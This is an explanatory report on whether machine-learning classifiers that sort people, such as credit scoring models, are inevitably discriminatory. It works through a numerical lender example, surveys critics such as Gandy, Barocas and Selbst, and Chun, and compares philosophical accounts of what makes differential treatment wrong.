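# Is discrimination unavoidable when machines classify people?

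## What does a classifier do to people, and what does "discrimination" mean?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. Lenders use classifiers to choose borrowers, employers to screen CVs and police forces to profile suspects. Many of these rules now come from machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule from records of past cases. Some scholars conclude that machine learning discriminates by its nature. Others hold that only some sorting of people is unjust, and that we can identify, measure and reduce the unjust part. The two camps disagree about morals and mathematics, but they also use the word "discrimination" for different things.

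Sorting people by statistics is much older than computers. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives an example from 1693, when Edmond Halley tabulated births and deaths in a small town to estimate life expectancy. Such estimates helped to price investments that paid out yearly until the holder died. In the textbook's account of the practice, an institution makes a table with one row for each person and one column for each measurement, then looks for patterns. It then makes what the textbook calls a "leap of faith" by deciding about one person as if that person will follow the pattern.

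### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a bank has files on its past borrowers. Each file contains features, which are facts the bank could observe when the person applied. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give income, property, family status, credit history, gender and criminal record as examples. The file also contains the target, which is what the bank wants to predict for new applicants. Here, the target is whether the person repaid the loan. In supervised learning, a computer uses cases where both the features and the target are recorded to search for a function that predicts the target from the features.

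A designer first picks a family of functions, such as all the linear ones. The learning algorithm then searches that family for the function whose outputs are closest to the recorded outcomes, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The designer has to restrict the family because infinitely many functions fit any set of past cases perfectly, and most of them do badly on new cases.

What comes out is usually a score, an estimate of how likely the outcome is. Write X for the features and Y for the target, with Y = 1 if the person repays. The ideal score for someone with features x is then

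r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with exactly those features who repay. No bank has enough past borrowers to fill in that share for every combination of features, so the model approximates. A score of 0.9, if it is accurate, means that nine in ten of the applicants who get it will repay. It gives no clue as to which nine, and *Classification* warns against reading it as the probability for one particular person.

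A lender turns the score into a decision by approving everyone above a threshold and rejecting everyone below it. The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. It would be 1/2 if lending to a defaulter cost as much as refusing a good borrower, but a default can lose most of the loan, while a repaid loan earns only the interest. Barocas and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. In units of that profit, a loan to someone with score p then earns p − 6(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than 6/7, or about 0.86. A bank that loses less on defaults could use the same model and approve people whom this lender rejects.

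The target involves choices too. Someone has to decide what counts as "default," and a different definition would classify different people as bad borrowers. In US Federal Reserve data on credit scores from 2003, people counted as bad performers if they fell 90 days behind on any account or acquired a new collection account or public record item.

### Two senses of "discriminate"

Žliobaitė (2015) points out in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* that the Latin root of "discrimination" means "a distinguishing". In its older sense, to discriminate is to tell things apart. In politics and law, the word now commonly means wronging someone by treating them worse, typically because of their race, sex or the like.

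People build classifiers to discriminate in the older sense. In *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that the point of many applications is to work out "how to treat different people differently — that is, to discriminate between them". They instead use "discrimination" to mean treatment that systematically puts one social group at a disadvantage relative to others. In a footnote to *Conscientious Classification*, a guide for data scientists, D'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) similarly reserve the word for differentiated, usually negative, treatment based on membership in a legally protected class. They add that discrimination in the neutral sense is "generally the goal of machine learning".

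The meaning of "discrimination" has changed. *Wrongful discrimination* (Willemsen, Degn and colleagues, 2024) examined the adjectives used before the word in two centuries of American English. In the early nineteenth century they included "nice", "just" and "careful", and in 1846 a reviewer praised an author for summing up a preacher's qualities "with nice discrimination". From the 1860s writers began to use "unjust" and "unfair". By the 1930s those phrases were in decline and "racial discrimination" was replacing them. The researchers argue that the noun itself had come to express disapproval, so writers no longer needed an adjective to do so.

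In one experiment by Willemsen and colleagues, 1,256 English speakers rated how contradictory sentences were on a scale from 1 to 9. One sentence was "The corporation's policy is discriminatory but it is not morally wrong." The average rating was 6.0 with "discriminatory", 2.5 with "selective", and 1.8 with neutral words such as "new". They conclude that "discrimination is wrongful" is a tautology. That seems too strong, because the midpoint of the scale is 5, the answers varied widely, and words like "racist" and "sexist" scored 7.2 in the same test. Many participants must have heard no contradiction. Still, the result explains why "classifiers discriminate" sounds like an accusation even when the speaker only means that classifiers sort.

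Philosophers also have a neutral sense of "discrimination", but it is narrower than the engineers'. Sangiuliano's *Discrimination*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, starts from a generic definition on which something discriminates against a person if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. This leaves open whether the discrimination is wrong. The encyclopedia's previous entry, also titled *Discrimination*, explains why different treatment alone is not enough. The segregation laws of the American South treated white people differently from Black people just as much as they treated Black people differently from white people, but nobody thinks those laws discriminated against white people. Žliobaitė makes a matching point about machine learning, where discrimination can arise only if one output is better to receive than another, as a loan is better than no loan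 and a 3% interest rate is better than 5%.

In this report, *differentiation* means treating people differently on any ground, whether or not it is morally objectionable. *Wrongful discrimination* means differentiation that is morally objectionable, and so does "discrimination" on its own unless the context shows otherwise.

### Protected characteristics, proxies and averages

A *protected characteristic* is a trait that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. For American lenders, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. European Union directives cover, among others, ethnic origin, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation.

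A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. The best-known case is the American postcode. Banks that refused loans across whole neighborhoods, a practice known as redlining, could exclude mostly non-white residents without asking about race. Proxies can also be weaker and less obvious. *Classification* mentions that visiting Pinterest had a slight correlation with being female. One such clue reveals very little, but a browsing history contains hundreds, and together they can identify a person's gender with fair accuracy. Even photographs of the retina can be used to do this. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data may therefore change almost nothing, because if the remaining features encode it, training can produce practically the same classifier.

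*Statistical discrimination* is treating a person according to what is true on average of people who share some trait. The term comes from economics, and "discrimination" in it is neutral. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the idea to papers by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. Earlier theory had explained unequal wages by employers' dislike of a group, but wages can be unequal in Phelps's model even though the employer dislikes no one. The employer estimates an applicant's productivity by combining a noisy test result with the average for the applicant's group. The noisier the test, the more weight the employer gives the average, so two people from different groups can get different wages despite having the same result.

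Economists also call group membership a "proxy" here, which can be confusing. Phelps's employer uses group membership as a proxy for productivity, whereas a redlining bank uses the postcode, which is a proxy for group membership.

The last term is *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. If 72 of every 100 applicants in a group would repay, its base rate of repayment is 72%.

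### A lender and 2,000 applicants

Suppose a lender uses a model to score 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, which differ in some protected characteristic. The model gives each applicant a score of either 0.9 or 0.3, and the lender approves only those who score 0.9.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 700 | 630 | 70 | approve |
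| A | 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 210 | reject |
| **A, total** | | **1,000** | **720** | **280** | **70% approved** |
| B | 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 30 | approve |
| B | 0.3 | 700 | 210 | 490 | reject |
| **B, total** | | **1,000** | **480** | **520** | **30% approved** |

For rejected applicants, "would repay" means that they would have repaid if they had got the loan. A real lender rarely finds this out, but in this example it is given.

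The scores are accurate in both groups. Among people who score 0.9, 90% repay in both A (630 of 700) and B (270 of 300), and among those who score 0.3, 30% repay in either group. The cut-off also makes commercial sense. A repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 6, so a loan at 0.9 earns 0.3 units on average and a loan at 0.3 loses 3.9. However, the base rates of repayment differ, at 72% in A and 48% in B.

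Has the lender wronged anyone? An applicant from B with a score of 0.9 gets the same decision as an applicant from A with that score, because approval depends only on the score. Yet people in B get loans at less than half the rate of people in A, and the lender turns away 210 people in B who would have repaid, compared with 90 in A. Other facts that might matter are missing from the table, such as which features produced the scores, whether they included postcodes, and why fewer people in B would repay. Perhaps people in B have lower incomes because employers have long refused to hire them.

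### What "unavoidable" can mean

Someone who looks at this lender and says that discrimination is unavoidable could be making any of three claims.

In the older sense of the word, to discriminate is to differentiate, and every classifier does this unless it gives everybody the same output. Gandy (2011), in *Consumer Protection in Cyberspace*, writes of systems that sort consumers that "discrimination is what they are designed to do", and in this sense he is plainly right. A model that predicts "no fatal accident this year" for every driver will almost always be correct, but it can't tell risky drivers from safe ones. The same applies to human decisions, since a loan officer can avoid differentiating only by approving everyone, rejecting everyone or drawing lots.

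A much stronger claim is that every classifier wrongs someone. The fact that classifiers sort people doesn't establish this without a moral argument about what people owe one another. That argument might start from mistakes, since any imperfect classifier will refuse some people who would have repaid a loan, but this argument also requires showing that an honest mistake can be a wrong. Or it might start from consequences. Gandy leaves malice out of his account and focuses on cumulative disadvantage, in which one adverse decision worsens a person's or a group's position in later ones. For example, someone who is refused a loan may be unable to buy a car, which puts some jobs out of reach.

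The remaining claim is a mathematical one, that no classifier can meet every reasonable test of fairness. Researchers have proposed dozens of such tests. *Classification* reduces them to three basic kinds and proves that, outside special cases, no two of the three can hold together when base rates differ between groups. The lender's base rates, 72% and 48%, do differ, so any useful score it adopts will fail some reasonable-looking test. This shows that the lender wrongs people only if failing such a test is a way of wronging them, which the proofs do not establish.

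## Why do some scholars say that sorting technology discriminates by design?

Scholars who make a moral case against sorting technology start from why companies want to sort people, what happens to the people who lose out, the records the sorting relies on, or the statistical method itself.

### What the tools are for

Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, made this charge early. His book *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) is about large companies that gather data on people as employees, citizens and consumers. Scholars usually discussed such data-gathering as a threat to privacy, and for a while so did Gandy. In his public lecture *Race and Cumulative Disadvantage*, Gandy (2007) recalled reminding himself that "what I was really talking about was discrimination".

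Gandy's 2011 essay on consumer protection gives the reasoning behind the remark that these systems are designed to discriminate. Companies value them because they sort people into classes relevant to a decision. The classes guide a choice between people, and every such choice leaves winners and losers. Gandy therefore calls the systems "discriminatory technologies".

The meaning shifts in that last step. The premises need only the neutral sense of "discrimination", which is telling people apart, but most readers will take "discriminatory" in the conclusion as an accusation. A hospital scan that picks out patients with tumors is also designed to tell people apart, and its results may decide who gets treatment first, but nobody thinks this design wrongs the other patients.

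In the 2007 lecture, Gandy describes the main use of the panoptic sort as increasing "power and profit through the minimization of risk". An institution sorts people by how risky they are to itself, and the people it labels risky then run risks of their own, such as losing an opportunity or coming under closer surveillance. This is a moral complaint about who bears the risk, and it doesn't depend on a double meaning. But it concerns the aims of whoever uses the tools, since a city could use the same statistics to find households that need help with heating bills. In the 2011 essay, Gandy sets out to show that unequal outcomes arise from errors and side effects, so his case doesn't rest on those aims.

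### What happens to the people who lose out

Gandy took the term "cumulative disadvantage" from a US National Research Council panel that studied how to measure racial discrimination. The panel objected that researchers usually look at one kind of decision at one moment, and so miss effects that build up over a lifetime or spread from one area of life to another. Gandy thinks the most important of these effects start with housing, where segregation leads to segregation at school and then at work. He gives the most weight to encounters with the criminal justice system.

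Sorting can also produce the evidence used to justify it. Gandy retells a story by the economist Glenn Loury about taxi drivers who believe that Black men are more likely than white men to rob them, and so stop for fewer Black men. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 Black men hail taxis and ten of them, or 1%, intend to rob the driver. If half of the honest men give up and take the bus, 505 men are left, and the ten robbers are now nearly 2% of them. The share rose only because honest men left, but it gives the drivers stronger evidence for their belief.

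Something similar could happen with the lender and its 2,000 applicants. The lender turns away 90 people in A and 210 in B who would have repaid. Suppose the refusal leaves a tenth of those in each group unable to repay a loan the following year. If nothing else changes, the base rate of repayment falls from 72% to 71.1% in A and from 48% to 45.9% in B. The gap between the groups grows from 24 points to 25.2, and a model trained on the new records would be accurate in scoring B lower than before.

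This version of the argument describes a harm, so it doesn't depend on how we define "discrimination". Its moral premise is that institutions should avoid adding to a disadvantage that earlier injustice created. Some philosophers call this wrong compounding injustice. But the argument doesn't show that sorting technology discriminates "by design". Loury's drivers cause the same kind of harm without any sorting technology. Whether the gap grows also depends on what happens after the decision, so a lender that offered small starter loans to the people it refused might shrink the gap while using the same scores.

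Gandy also argues that sampling error is unavoidable, even when researchers follow every rule, and that predictions about the future are wrong more often than descriptions of the past. That is true, but purely random errors would affect people in both A and B, though the errors would be larger for whichever group had fewer records. To explain a lasting disadvantage, Gandy also has to rely on his claim that most errors in data are not random but reflect the theories, goals and instruments of the people who collected the data.

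### What the records carry over

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained how this happens in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article they first posted in 2014 and published in 2016. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained the same steps to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, using examples from hiring.

The first step is choosing a target for the system to predict. An employer wants "good" employees, but the target must be measurable, such as how long people stay in the job. Reasonable people will disagree about how to define "good", and each definition may be harder or easier on a protected group. If a lender counted everyone who ever paid late as a bad borrower, people with irregular wages would look worse even if they always paid in the end.

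The labels, which are the recorded outcomes a model learns from, can also be biased. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may reject them too. Even small errors in the labels can do damage. Suppose the lender's past borrowers resembled its present applicants, but its staff were too quick to write off loans to people from B. In the top band, 270 of every 300 borrowers from B repaid, but the files wrongly show 15 of those 270 as defaults. The recorded repayment rate is then 255 in 300, or 85%, which is just below the lender's threshold of 6/7, about 85.7%. If the features allow the model to tell B from A, the lender now rejects all 300 applicants from B in that band. If they don't, the combined recorded rate for both groups is 88.5%, and everyone in the top band still gets a loan.

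Sampling can go wrong even when every label is correct. Suppose a firm has only a few older employees, and the ones who excel have different credentials from the many younger employees who excel. Training will then give little weight to the credentials of the older workers who excel, because the firm has so few examples of them.

The choice of features matters because some groups are harder to assess from the facts that employers usually have. Many employers give enormous weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation will overlook more of the capable people in those groups. More detailed information would help, but employers would have to pay to collect it, whereas they get the university's name from the CV for free.

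The lender example illustrates this trade-off. Suppose rent records would split the 700 low scorers in B into a group of 200, of whom 180 would repay, and a group of 500, of whom 30 would. The lender could approve the 200 at the same 90% repayment rate as its other loans, raising B's approval rate from 30% to 50%. The extra loans would earn it 60 units, so it would gain only if rent records for all 700 people cost less than that. In this case, differentiating more between people would make the result less unequal, which is hard to reconcile with the view that differentiation is itself the problem.

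The last mechanism is the use of proxies. Evolv, a company whose software predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American housing is racially segregated, that distance can also carry information about race. Evolv chose not to use it, but other companies did use it to predict who would quit.

Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" from models that discriminate because they are "too good". Bad labels and skewed samples produce the first kind, which better data would improve. A proxy such as distance from work produces the second kind. It does predict who will quit, so a model that uses it accurately reproduces an unequal distribution of advantages that the employer didn't create.

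The moral argument differs between the two cases. If an employer rejects a woman because its earlier managers disliked women's colleges, she suffers indirectly from their prejudice, and most people would readily agree that something has gone wrong. But when a firm accurately predicts who will quit, its critics have to explain why it is wrong to act on a true and relevant fact. To do so, they need a premise like Gandy's about adding to existing disadvantage.

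Neither work concludes that machine learning discriminates by its nature. Barocas and Selbst describe what data mining *can* do when people adopt it "without care". They also see "good reasons" to regard it as a potential boon to civil rights, and they report that tools which look beyond formal credentials have made some workforces more diverse. They are less hopeful about fixing the problem. They write that when records come from past intentional discrimination, there is often "no obvious method to adjust historical data to rid it of this taint".

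### What the method assumes

In *Discriminating Data*, the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun (2021) objects to assumptions within the statistics. She traces correlation and linear regression to British eugenicists, who wanted to breed what they considered a better population. Much of machine learning builds on correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.

Her main objection is to how developers test models, and it doesn't depend on that ancestry. Developers usually check how well a model predicts past records, which someone has selected. If those records describe a racist and sexist past, only racist and sexist predictions will pass the test. The lender's 15 false defaults are a small example. Measured against the lender's files, a model that gave B's top band its true repayment rate of 90% would look less accurate than one that gave it 85%.

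Chun also criticizes homophily, the assumption that similar people tend to connect with one another. The idea comes from mid-twentieth-century research on white residents' attitudes to biracial public housing. According to Chun, researchers originally tried to explain homophily, but network scientists now start by assuming it. A recommendation system that relies on it predicts a person's tastes from those of similar people, then brings these similar people closer together. This makes segregation look like the sum of everyone's preferences and obscures the part that institutions and money played in it.

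Chun's earlier essay on homophily, in *Pattern Discrimination* (Apprich, Chun and colleagues, 2018), includes the example of the "heat list" on which Chicago police put the people they thought most likely to murder someone or be murdered. The police drew it up from people's social ties and personal histories without using racial categories, but Chun argues that it sorted people by race anyway because it relied on neighborhoods and acquaintances. Homicides did not fall. An evaluation she cites found that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not on it. She takes this as evidence that predictions help bring about what they predict. The result might also reflect how police used the list, because officers who treat people at risk as suspects will arrest more of them. A city could instead have used the same names to offer protection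 or work.

Clemens Apprich's introduction to the collection makes the most general claim, that choosing and applying patterns is never neutral and is "in itself a highly political issue". In computer science, "pattern discrimination" is a technical term for imposing an identity on incoming data to filter information out of it. Florian Cramer's essay supports Apprich by arguing that data are never pure, so the analysis always involves interpretation, even when this isn't acknowledged. The artist and writer Hito Steyerl gives the example of consultants who studied the guests of a luxury hotel chain. They found records of groups of 17-year-olds from a wealthy Middle Eastern country staying at its hotels, and dismissed them as errors until someone found that the teenagers were real. Steyerl compares the consultants to the citizens of ancient Greece who, in a fable by the philosopher Jacques Rancière,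 heard speech from wealthy local men and only noise from women, slaves and foreigners.

The essays make a persuasive case that someone chooses the categories and could have chosen others, but a political choice isn't necessarily wrongful. A museum that ends free entry at 18 has made such a choice, and a 19-year-old who has to pay has no obvious grievance. In the hotel case, somebody checked the consultants' assumption, found that it was false, and corrected it.

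Some summaries of Chun's *Discriminating Data* make the book sound like a judgment on the technology as a whole. The notice for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *"Discriminating Data" Book Discussion with Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* presents polarization as "a goal—not an error" of machine learning. Galloway's review, *Big Bro*, summarizes much of the book as showing that "data is designed to discriminate".

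But Chun says she doesn't mean to condemn these tools "as inherently eugenicist". She thinks the history of correlation matters, but "not because it predisposes all uses of correlation towards eugenics". Nor does she consider proxies inherently innocent or guilty. Her introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, proposes using existing AI systems to diagnose inequality, treating their discriminatory predictions as evidence of past discrimination. She compares these systems to climate models, arguing that when a trustworthy model predicts two degrees of warming, people should try to prevent that warming rather than alter the model.

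The remaining claim is about network science and machine learning "as currently configured", and it is stronger for some systems than for others. A friend recommender builds on homophily, while the lender's model may contain nothing about who knows whom. The point about testing a model against a biased past applies to both, but only to the extent that the records are biased. Galloway also notices a gap in the moral part of the argument. Chun objects both to people who ignore differences and to systems that divide people by them, and she wants a world that values difference. He asks how to tell the good kind from the bad, which a lender would need to know to follow her advice.

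### One word for several complaints

The question is difficult partly because critics use "discrimination" for complaints that have little in common. In a short 2014 survey, *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas collected statements by regulators, researchers and people in the industry and asked what each was objecting to. The last column of this table is an addition to his analysis.

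| Critic | Example | What is supposed to be wrong | Would a more accurate model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alistair Croll, conference chair | A firm guesses people's race from their taste in music and refuses them loans | Deliberate exclusion that is hard to detect | No, it would make the guesses better |
| Kate Crawford, researcher | Boston's Street Bump app detects potholes through drivers' smartphones, which fewer people own in poorer areas | A skewed sample | Yes, if the city gathered data from everywhere |
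| David Vladeck, former regulator | An insurer thinks someone eats badly because they looked up deep fat fryers, but they were buying a gift | A false conclusion about a person | Yes |
| Julie Brill, regulator | A firm knows about someone's poor health or money troubles and treats them worse | Use of a *true* conclusion about a person | No, it would make things worse |
| Jason Schultz, legal scholar | Police patrol where a model predicts crime, find more crime there and send more patrols | Data that confirm themselves | Only if the data stopped depending on where police patrol |

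Better predictions could address Vladeck's worry that the insurer will get the shopper wrong, but Brill would object even if the insurer were right. Croll makes a related point about insurance, which works because people don't know who will fall ill. Once insurers can predict that, the healthy have less reason to share the cost with the sick, even if race and sex play no part in the prediction.

Barocas groups the complaints by their source. Some are about people who intend to exclude a protected group and use data mining as cover, and he notes that in these cases the prejudice isn't in the data mining itself. Others are about avoidable errors, and the rest are about decision-makers who have become too good at telling people apart. Complaints about intent and error are based on fair procedure, but complaints about accuracy have to be based on a fair distribution of outcomes, because the procedure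 may have been faultless. Barocas expects critics to find it increasingly hard to switch between these principles, since they call for different policies.

Of these complaints, the one about accurate classification best fits the phrase "by design". An insurer who correctly identifies sick people is using a classifier as its makers intended, whereas prejudiced users and bad samples are ways a classifier can go wrong. However, the moral case for this complaint is the least settled.

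### Compared with human judgment

A bank that replaces its model with a loan officer is still sorting people, and the officer also relies on past cases and impressions of groups. To blame the technology, a critic has to show that it does worse than the people it replaces, or that it does a kind of harm they don't.

Some of Gandy's own evidence counts against the claim that sorting technology discriminates by design. In the 2007 lecture, Gandy accepts that automated underwriting, in which software assesses mortgage applications, had substantially increased the number of African Americans who could buy a home. But government data from 2006 suggested that Black home buyers were 2.7 times as likely as white borrowers to get a high-cost subprime loan, and 3.3 times as likely among people with high incomes. Gandy concludes that Black borrowers who qualified for ordinary mortgages were steered toward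 expensive ones, and that race had "somewhere, somehow" got back into the process. The figures don't prove this, because income is only one part of creditworthiness. If Gandy is right, though, at least some of the harm came from steering that the software's assessments did not justify.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A loan officer who turns someone down may hide the reason or not know it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the outcome its designers chose to predict and the data they trained it on, and can resubmit an application with one detail changed to see whether the result changes. If staff can overrule the score, the records can show each time they did.

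Kleinberg and colleagues say this depends on regulation, and they accept that algorithms also give people new ways to build in past discrimination or express their own biases. Barocas and Selbst are more pessimistic about proving discrimination. They say its source can be unusually hard to identify or explain to a court, because the discrimination usually emerges from the process without anyone having chosen it.

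Much of this disagreement is about access to records. An investigator with the lender's files could compare them with bank statements and find the 15 false defaults, but a rejected applicant knows only that she was rejected. Gandy observes that a consumer can reasonably challenge a record of whether she paid a bill, but it is much less clear how she could begin to challenge a proprietary model's estimate that she will default.

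## What makes treating people differently wrong?

The lender in the example uses accurate scores that are relevant to whether people repay. To show that it wrongs anyone, a critic needs a moral premise. Philosophers have proposed several, which place the wrong in the trait a decision depends on, in the attitude of the person who decides, or in what the decision expresses and does. Because a machine has no beliefs or intentions, some of these premises are much harder to apply to it than others.

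### Irrelevant traits and traits beyond a person's control

Perhaps the most common explanation is that discrimination is wrong because it relies on irrelevant traits. An employer who rejects applicants because they are Black uses a fact that has no bearing on how well they would do the job. This explanation is easy to apply to machines, because a programmer can test whether a feature helps to predict an outcome without considering intent.

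A decision isn't discriminatory just because it relies on something irrelevant. Sangiuliano points out that an employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin does this without discriminating. And a decision can be discriminatory even when it relies on something relevant. Suppose a restaurant owner will lose racist customers if he hires people of a certain race. Race is then relevant to his profits, but rejecting people for it still seems discriminatory. A model that predicted each applicant's effect on sales could correctly find the same pattern.

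The lender's scores are accurate in both groups, but they could still depend on irrelevant information. Of the 700 low scorers in B, 210 would repay. Suppose that 200 of the 700 are in the low band only because they have no landline, and that their files otherwise match those of the 300 people in B whom the lender approves. If 180 of the 200 would repay, their rate is 90%, the same as in the top band, so having a landline makes no difference to repayment. Yet the low band as a whole still repays at 30%, and every number in the lender's table stays the same, so checking only whether the scores are accurate in each group would not reveal the problem.

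On another view, treating people differently is wrong when it penalizes them for a trait they can't control. This explains why many object when an insurer charges someone more because of their genes, even if genes are the best available guide to future health. But people can change their religion, and an employer who refuses to hire Muslims plainly discriminates. One could reply that nobody should have to give up a religion to get a job. That seems right, but it relies on the importance of religion rather than on lack of control. The view also counts some acceptable decisions as wrong, since an airline can justifiably refuse to employ blind people as pilots even though they can't control their blindness.

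Whether people control a trait is a fact about the trait, so this principle can also apply to a machine. But it is hard to apply to a lender, because an applicant's income depends partly on her choices and partly on her parents, her health and the local job market, and a credit score does not separate these influences.

### Why race and not handedness

An employer who turns away all left-handed applicants is judging them by an irrelevant trait they didn't choose. In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that we might still see this as merely arbitrary, because left-handers can apply elsewhere. That would change if schools, landlords, banks and other employers turned them away too, since handedness would then determine a person's position in society.

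The textbook calls this *systematic relative disadvantage*. One prejudiced manager can shut a person out of a job, and a whole profession can shut a group out of a career, but discrimination by race and gender has limited people's access to work, education, credit and housing all at once. Racial discrimination is especially damaging because people usually assign children to the race of their parents, so a family's losses can hold its children back before anyone has discriminated against them. Discrimination against left-handers would be less likely to build up across generations, because most left-handers have right-handed parents.

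Many philosophers restrict discrimination to *socially salient* groups. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines these as groups "important to the structure of social interactions" across a wide range of contexts. Groups defined by race, religion or gender qualify, but those defined by toenail length typically would not. Salience also depends on time and place. The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), gives the example of Tudor England, where the law reserved velvet in certain colors for high-ranking noblemen, and people took wearing it as a sign of superior moral character.

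White people and men also belong to socially salient groups, so the restricted definition can still cover discrimination against them. Some philosophers restrict it further, to groups that are already badly off. Benjamin Eidelson, another legal philosopher, rejects the salience requirement. He thinks that people who narrow the definition to exclude harmless-looking cases are deciding a moral question without arguing for their answer. This is a fair warning about the meaning of the word, but even if a single employer's rule against left-handers counts as discrimination, it does far less damage than a rule that every employer shares.

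Machine learning blurs the line between socially salient groups and other sets of people. A model may score people lower because they apply late at night from an old phone, though nobody thinks of those people as a group. If many lenders bought the same model, the same people could be refused everywhere without knowing what they had in common. They would be disadvantaged as a socially salient group can be, but without being recognized as a group.

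### The attitude of the person who decides

In 1992 the legal scholar Larry Alexander argued that discrimination is wrong when someone acts on a false belief that the victim, or the victim's group, has less moral worth than other people. The philosopher Richard Arneson took a similar view in 2006. This view explains why a racist employer does wrong even if his decision doesn't harm the applicant.

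An example from Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that the false belief is not what makes the treatment wrong. Suppose animals and humans have equal moral status. One scientist thinks animals are inferior and performs painful experiments on them. Her colleague believes they are our equals and performs the same experiments. Only the first scientist has a false belief, but she doesn't seem to show the animals any less respect than her colleague does.

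According to Sangiuliano, Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) explains the wrong as a failure to respect people as equals. Respecting them means making an effort to find out what their interests are and giving those interests as much weight as anyone else's. Both scientists fail to do this for the animals. A manager who fires a woman because of her sex also fails to respect her as an equal, whatever he believes about the worth of women, because her sex gives him no reason to discount her interests.

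Accounts like these have trouble with rules that do harm without any bad attitude behind them. Suppose a firm requires a high school diploma, and fewer Black than white people in the area have one. If the managers never thought about race and think no less of Black people, the firm has done nothing wrong on Alexander's account. Eidelson similarly doesn't regard neutral rules of this sort as discrimination in the moral sense, though he thinks the law may have good reasons to forbid them.

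A model has no beliefs about people's worth and doesn't weigh their interests, so on these accounts any wrong must lie with the people who build and use it. That may be enough to explain how automated decisions can wrong people. If a manager tells his staff to include postcodes in order to keep B out, the prejudice is his even though software makes every decision. Disrespect can also be less obvious. Suppose the lender knows that rent records would reveal 200 more reliable borrowers in B, but decides that buying the records isn't worth the trouble. If it would have bought them had those borrowers been in A, it has given the interests of people in B too little weight.

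### What a decision expresses

A state refuses to license drivers under 16, and a company avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. Both draw distinctions by age, but only the company's policy seems objectionable. In *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that such distinctions are wrong when they demean the people they affect. She thinks theories about prejudice, stereotypes or departures from merit don't fully explain why we judge some distinctions to be wrong and others acceptable.

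According to Moreau, a decision is demeaning in Hellman's sense only if it expresses that someone is less worthy of respect than others and whoever makes it has the power to put that person down. An employee who spits at her boss insults the boss, but in Hellman's view she usually lacks the standing to demean anyone above her. Moreau replies that standing also depends on social groups. If a white employee spits at a Black boss in front of white colleagues, the history between the groups can make the insult lower the boss's status.

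Hellman's account doesn't require bad intent. What an act expresses depends on how people can reasonably interpret it in its social setting, so a firm can demean women by excluding them even if its managers mean no insult. In principle, then, the account could cover a decision by software. But a slightly negative weight on one of several hundred details of someone's browsing history may have no clear public meaning, unlike a "no women" sign.

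Moreau also objects that the message a rule sends can't explain everything wrong with some rules. Many restaurants require waitresses to wear tight clothes and high heels while waiters dress comfortably. This expresses something about women, but the clothes would restrict their movement whatever the message. The same uniforms may exclude people whose religion requires other clothing, even if the restaurant overlooked them and expressed nothing about their worth. Hellman could reply that such neutral rules are wrong for another reason, which is that they compound an earlier injustice.

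### What a decision does to people

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) attributes the wrong of discrimination to the harm it causes. On this account, harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off without deserving it, and it can build up through many small decisions. This fits Gandy's concept of cumulative disadvantage. The account also applies easily to machines, because people can lose a job or a loan through a decision that nobody thought about.

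Critics test the account with a case in which no one ends up worse off. A manager fires a woman because he dislikes women, but convincingly blames her performance. She soon finds a better-paid job, nobody learns his real reason, and women in general are no worse off. Most people feel that he wronged her anyway. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the case reveals the manager's bad character without showing that his act was wrong. Another defense is that people should follow a rule against discrimination even when breaking it would be harmless, because they will often judge badly if they decide case by case. Sangiuliano also mentions the worry that a single decision may add so little to a group's disadvantage that it is hard to blame the person who made it. This worry is weaker for a large lender whose model decides thousands of applications than for one loan officer.

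Harm to the lender's applicants is also hard to count. The 210 people in B who were refused but would have repaid have probably lost something. The other 490 would have defaulted, and some of them may be better off without a debt they couldn't pay. A critic who relies on harm therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which approval rates alone don't show.

In her 2018 account of compounding injustice, Hellman considers past wrongs as well as future effects. Suppose officials once kept a minority out of good schools, and an employer now uses education to decide whom to fire. Hellman argues that the employer, though it had no part in running the schools, becomes implicated in the old injustice and amplifies it. This gives critics of accurate prediction the premise they were missing, that using a true and relevant fact can be wrong if injustice made it true.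 A machine can amplify an injustice too, for instance if the lender's refusals leave people in B less able to repay later loans.

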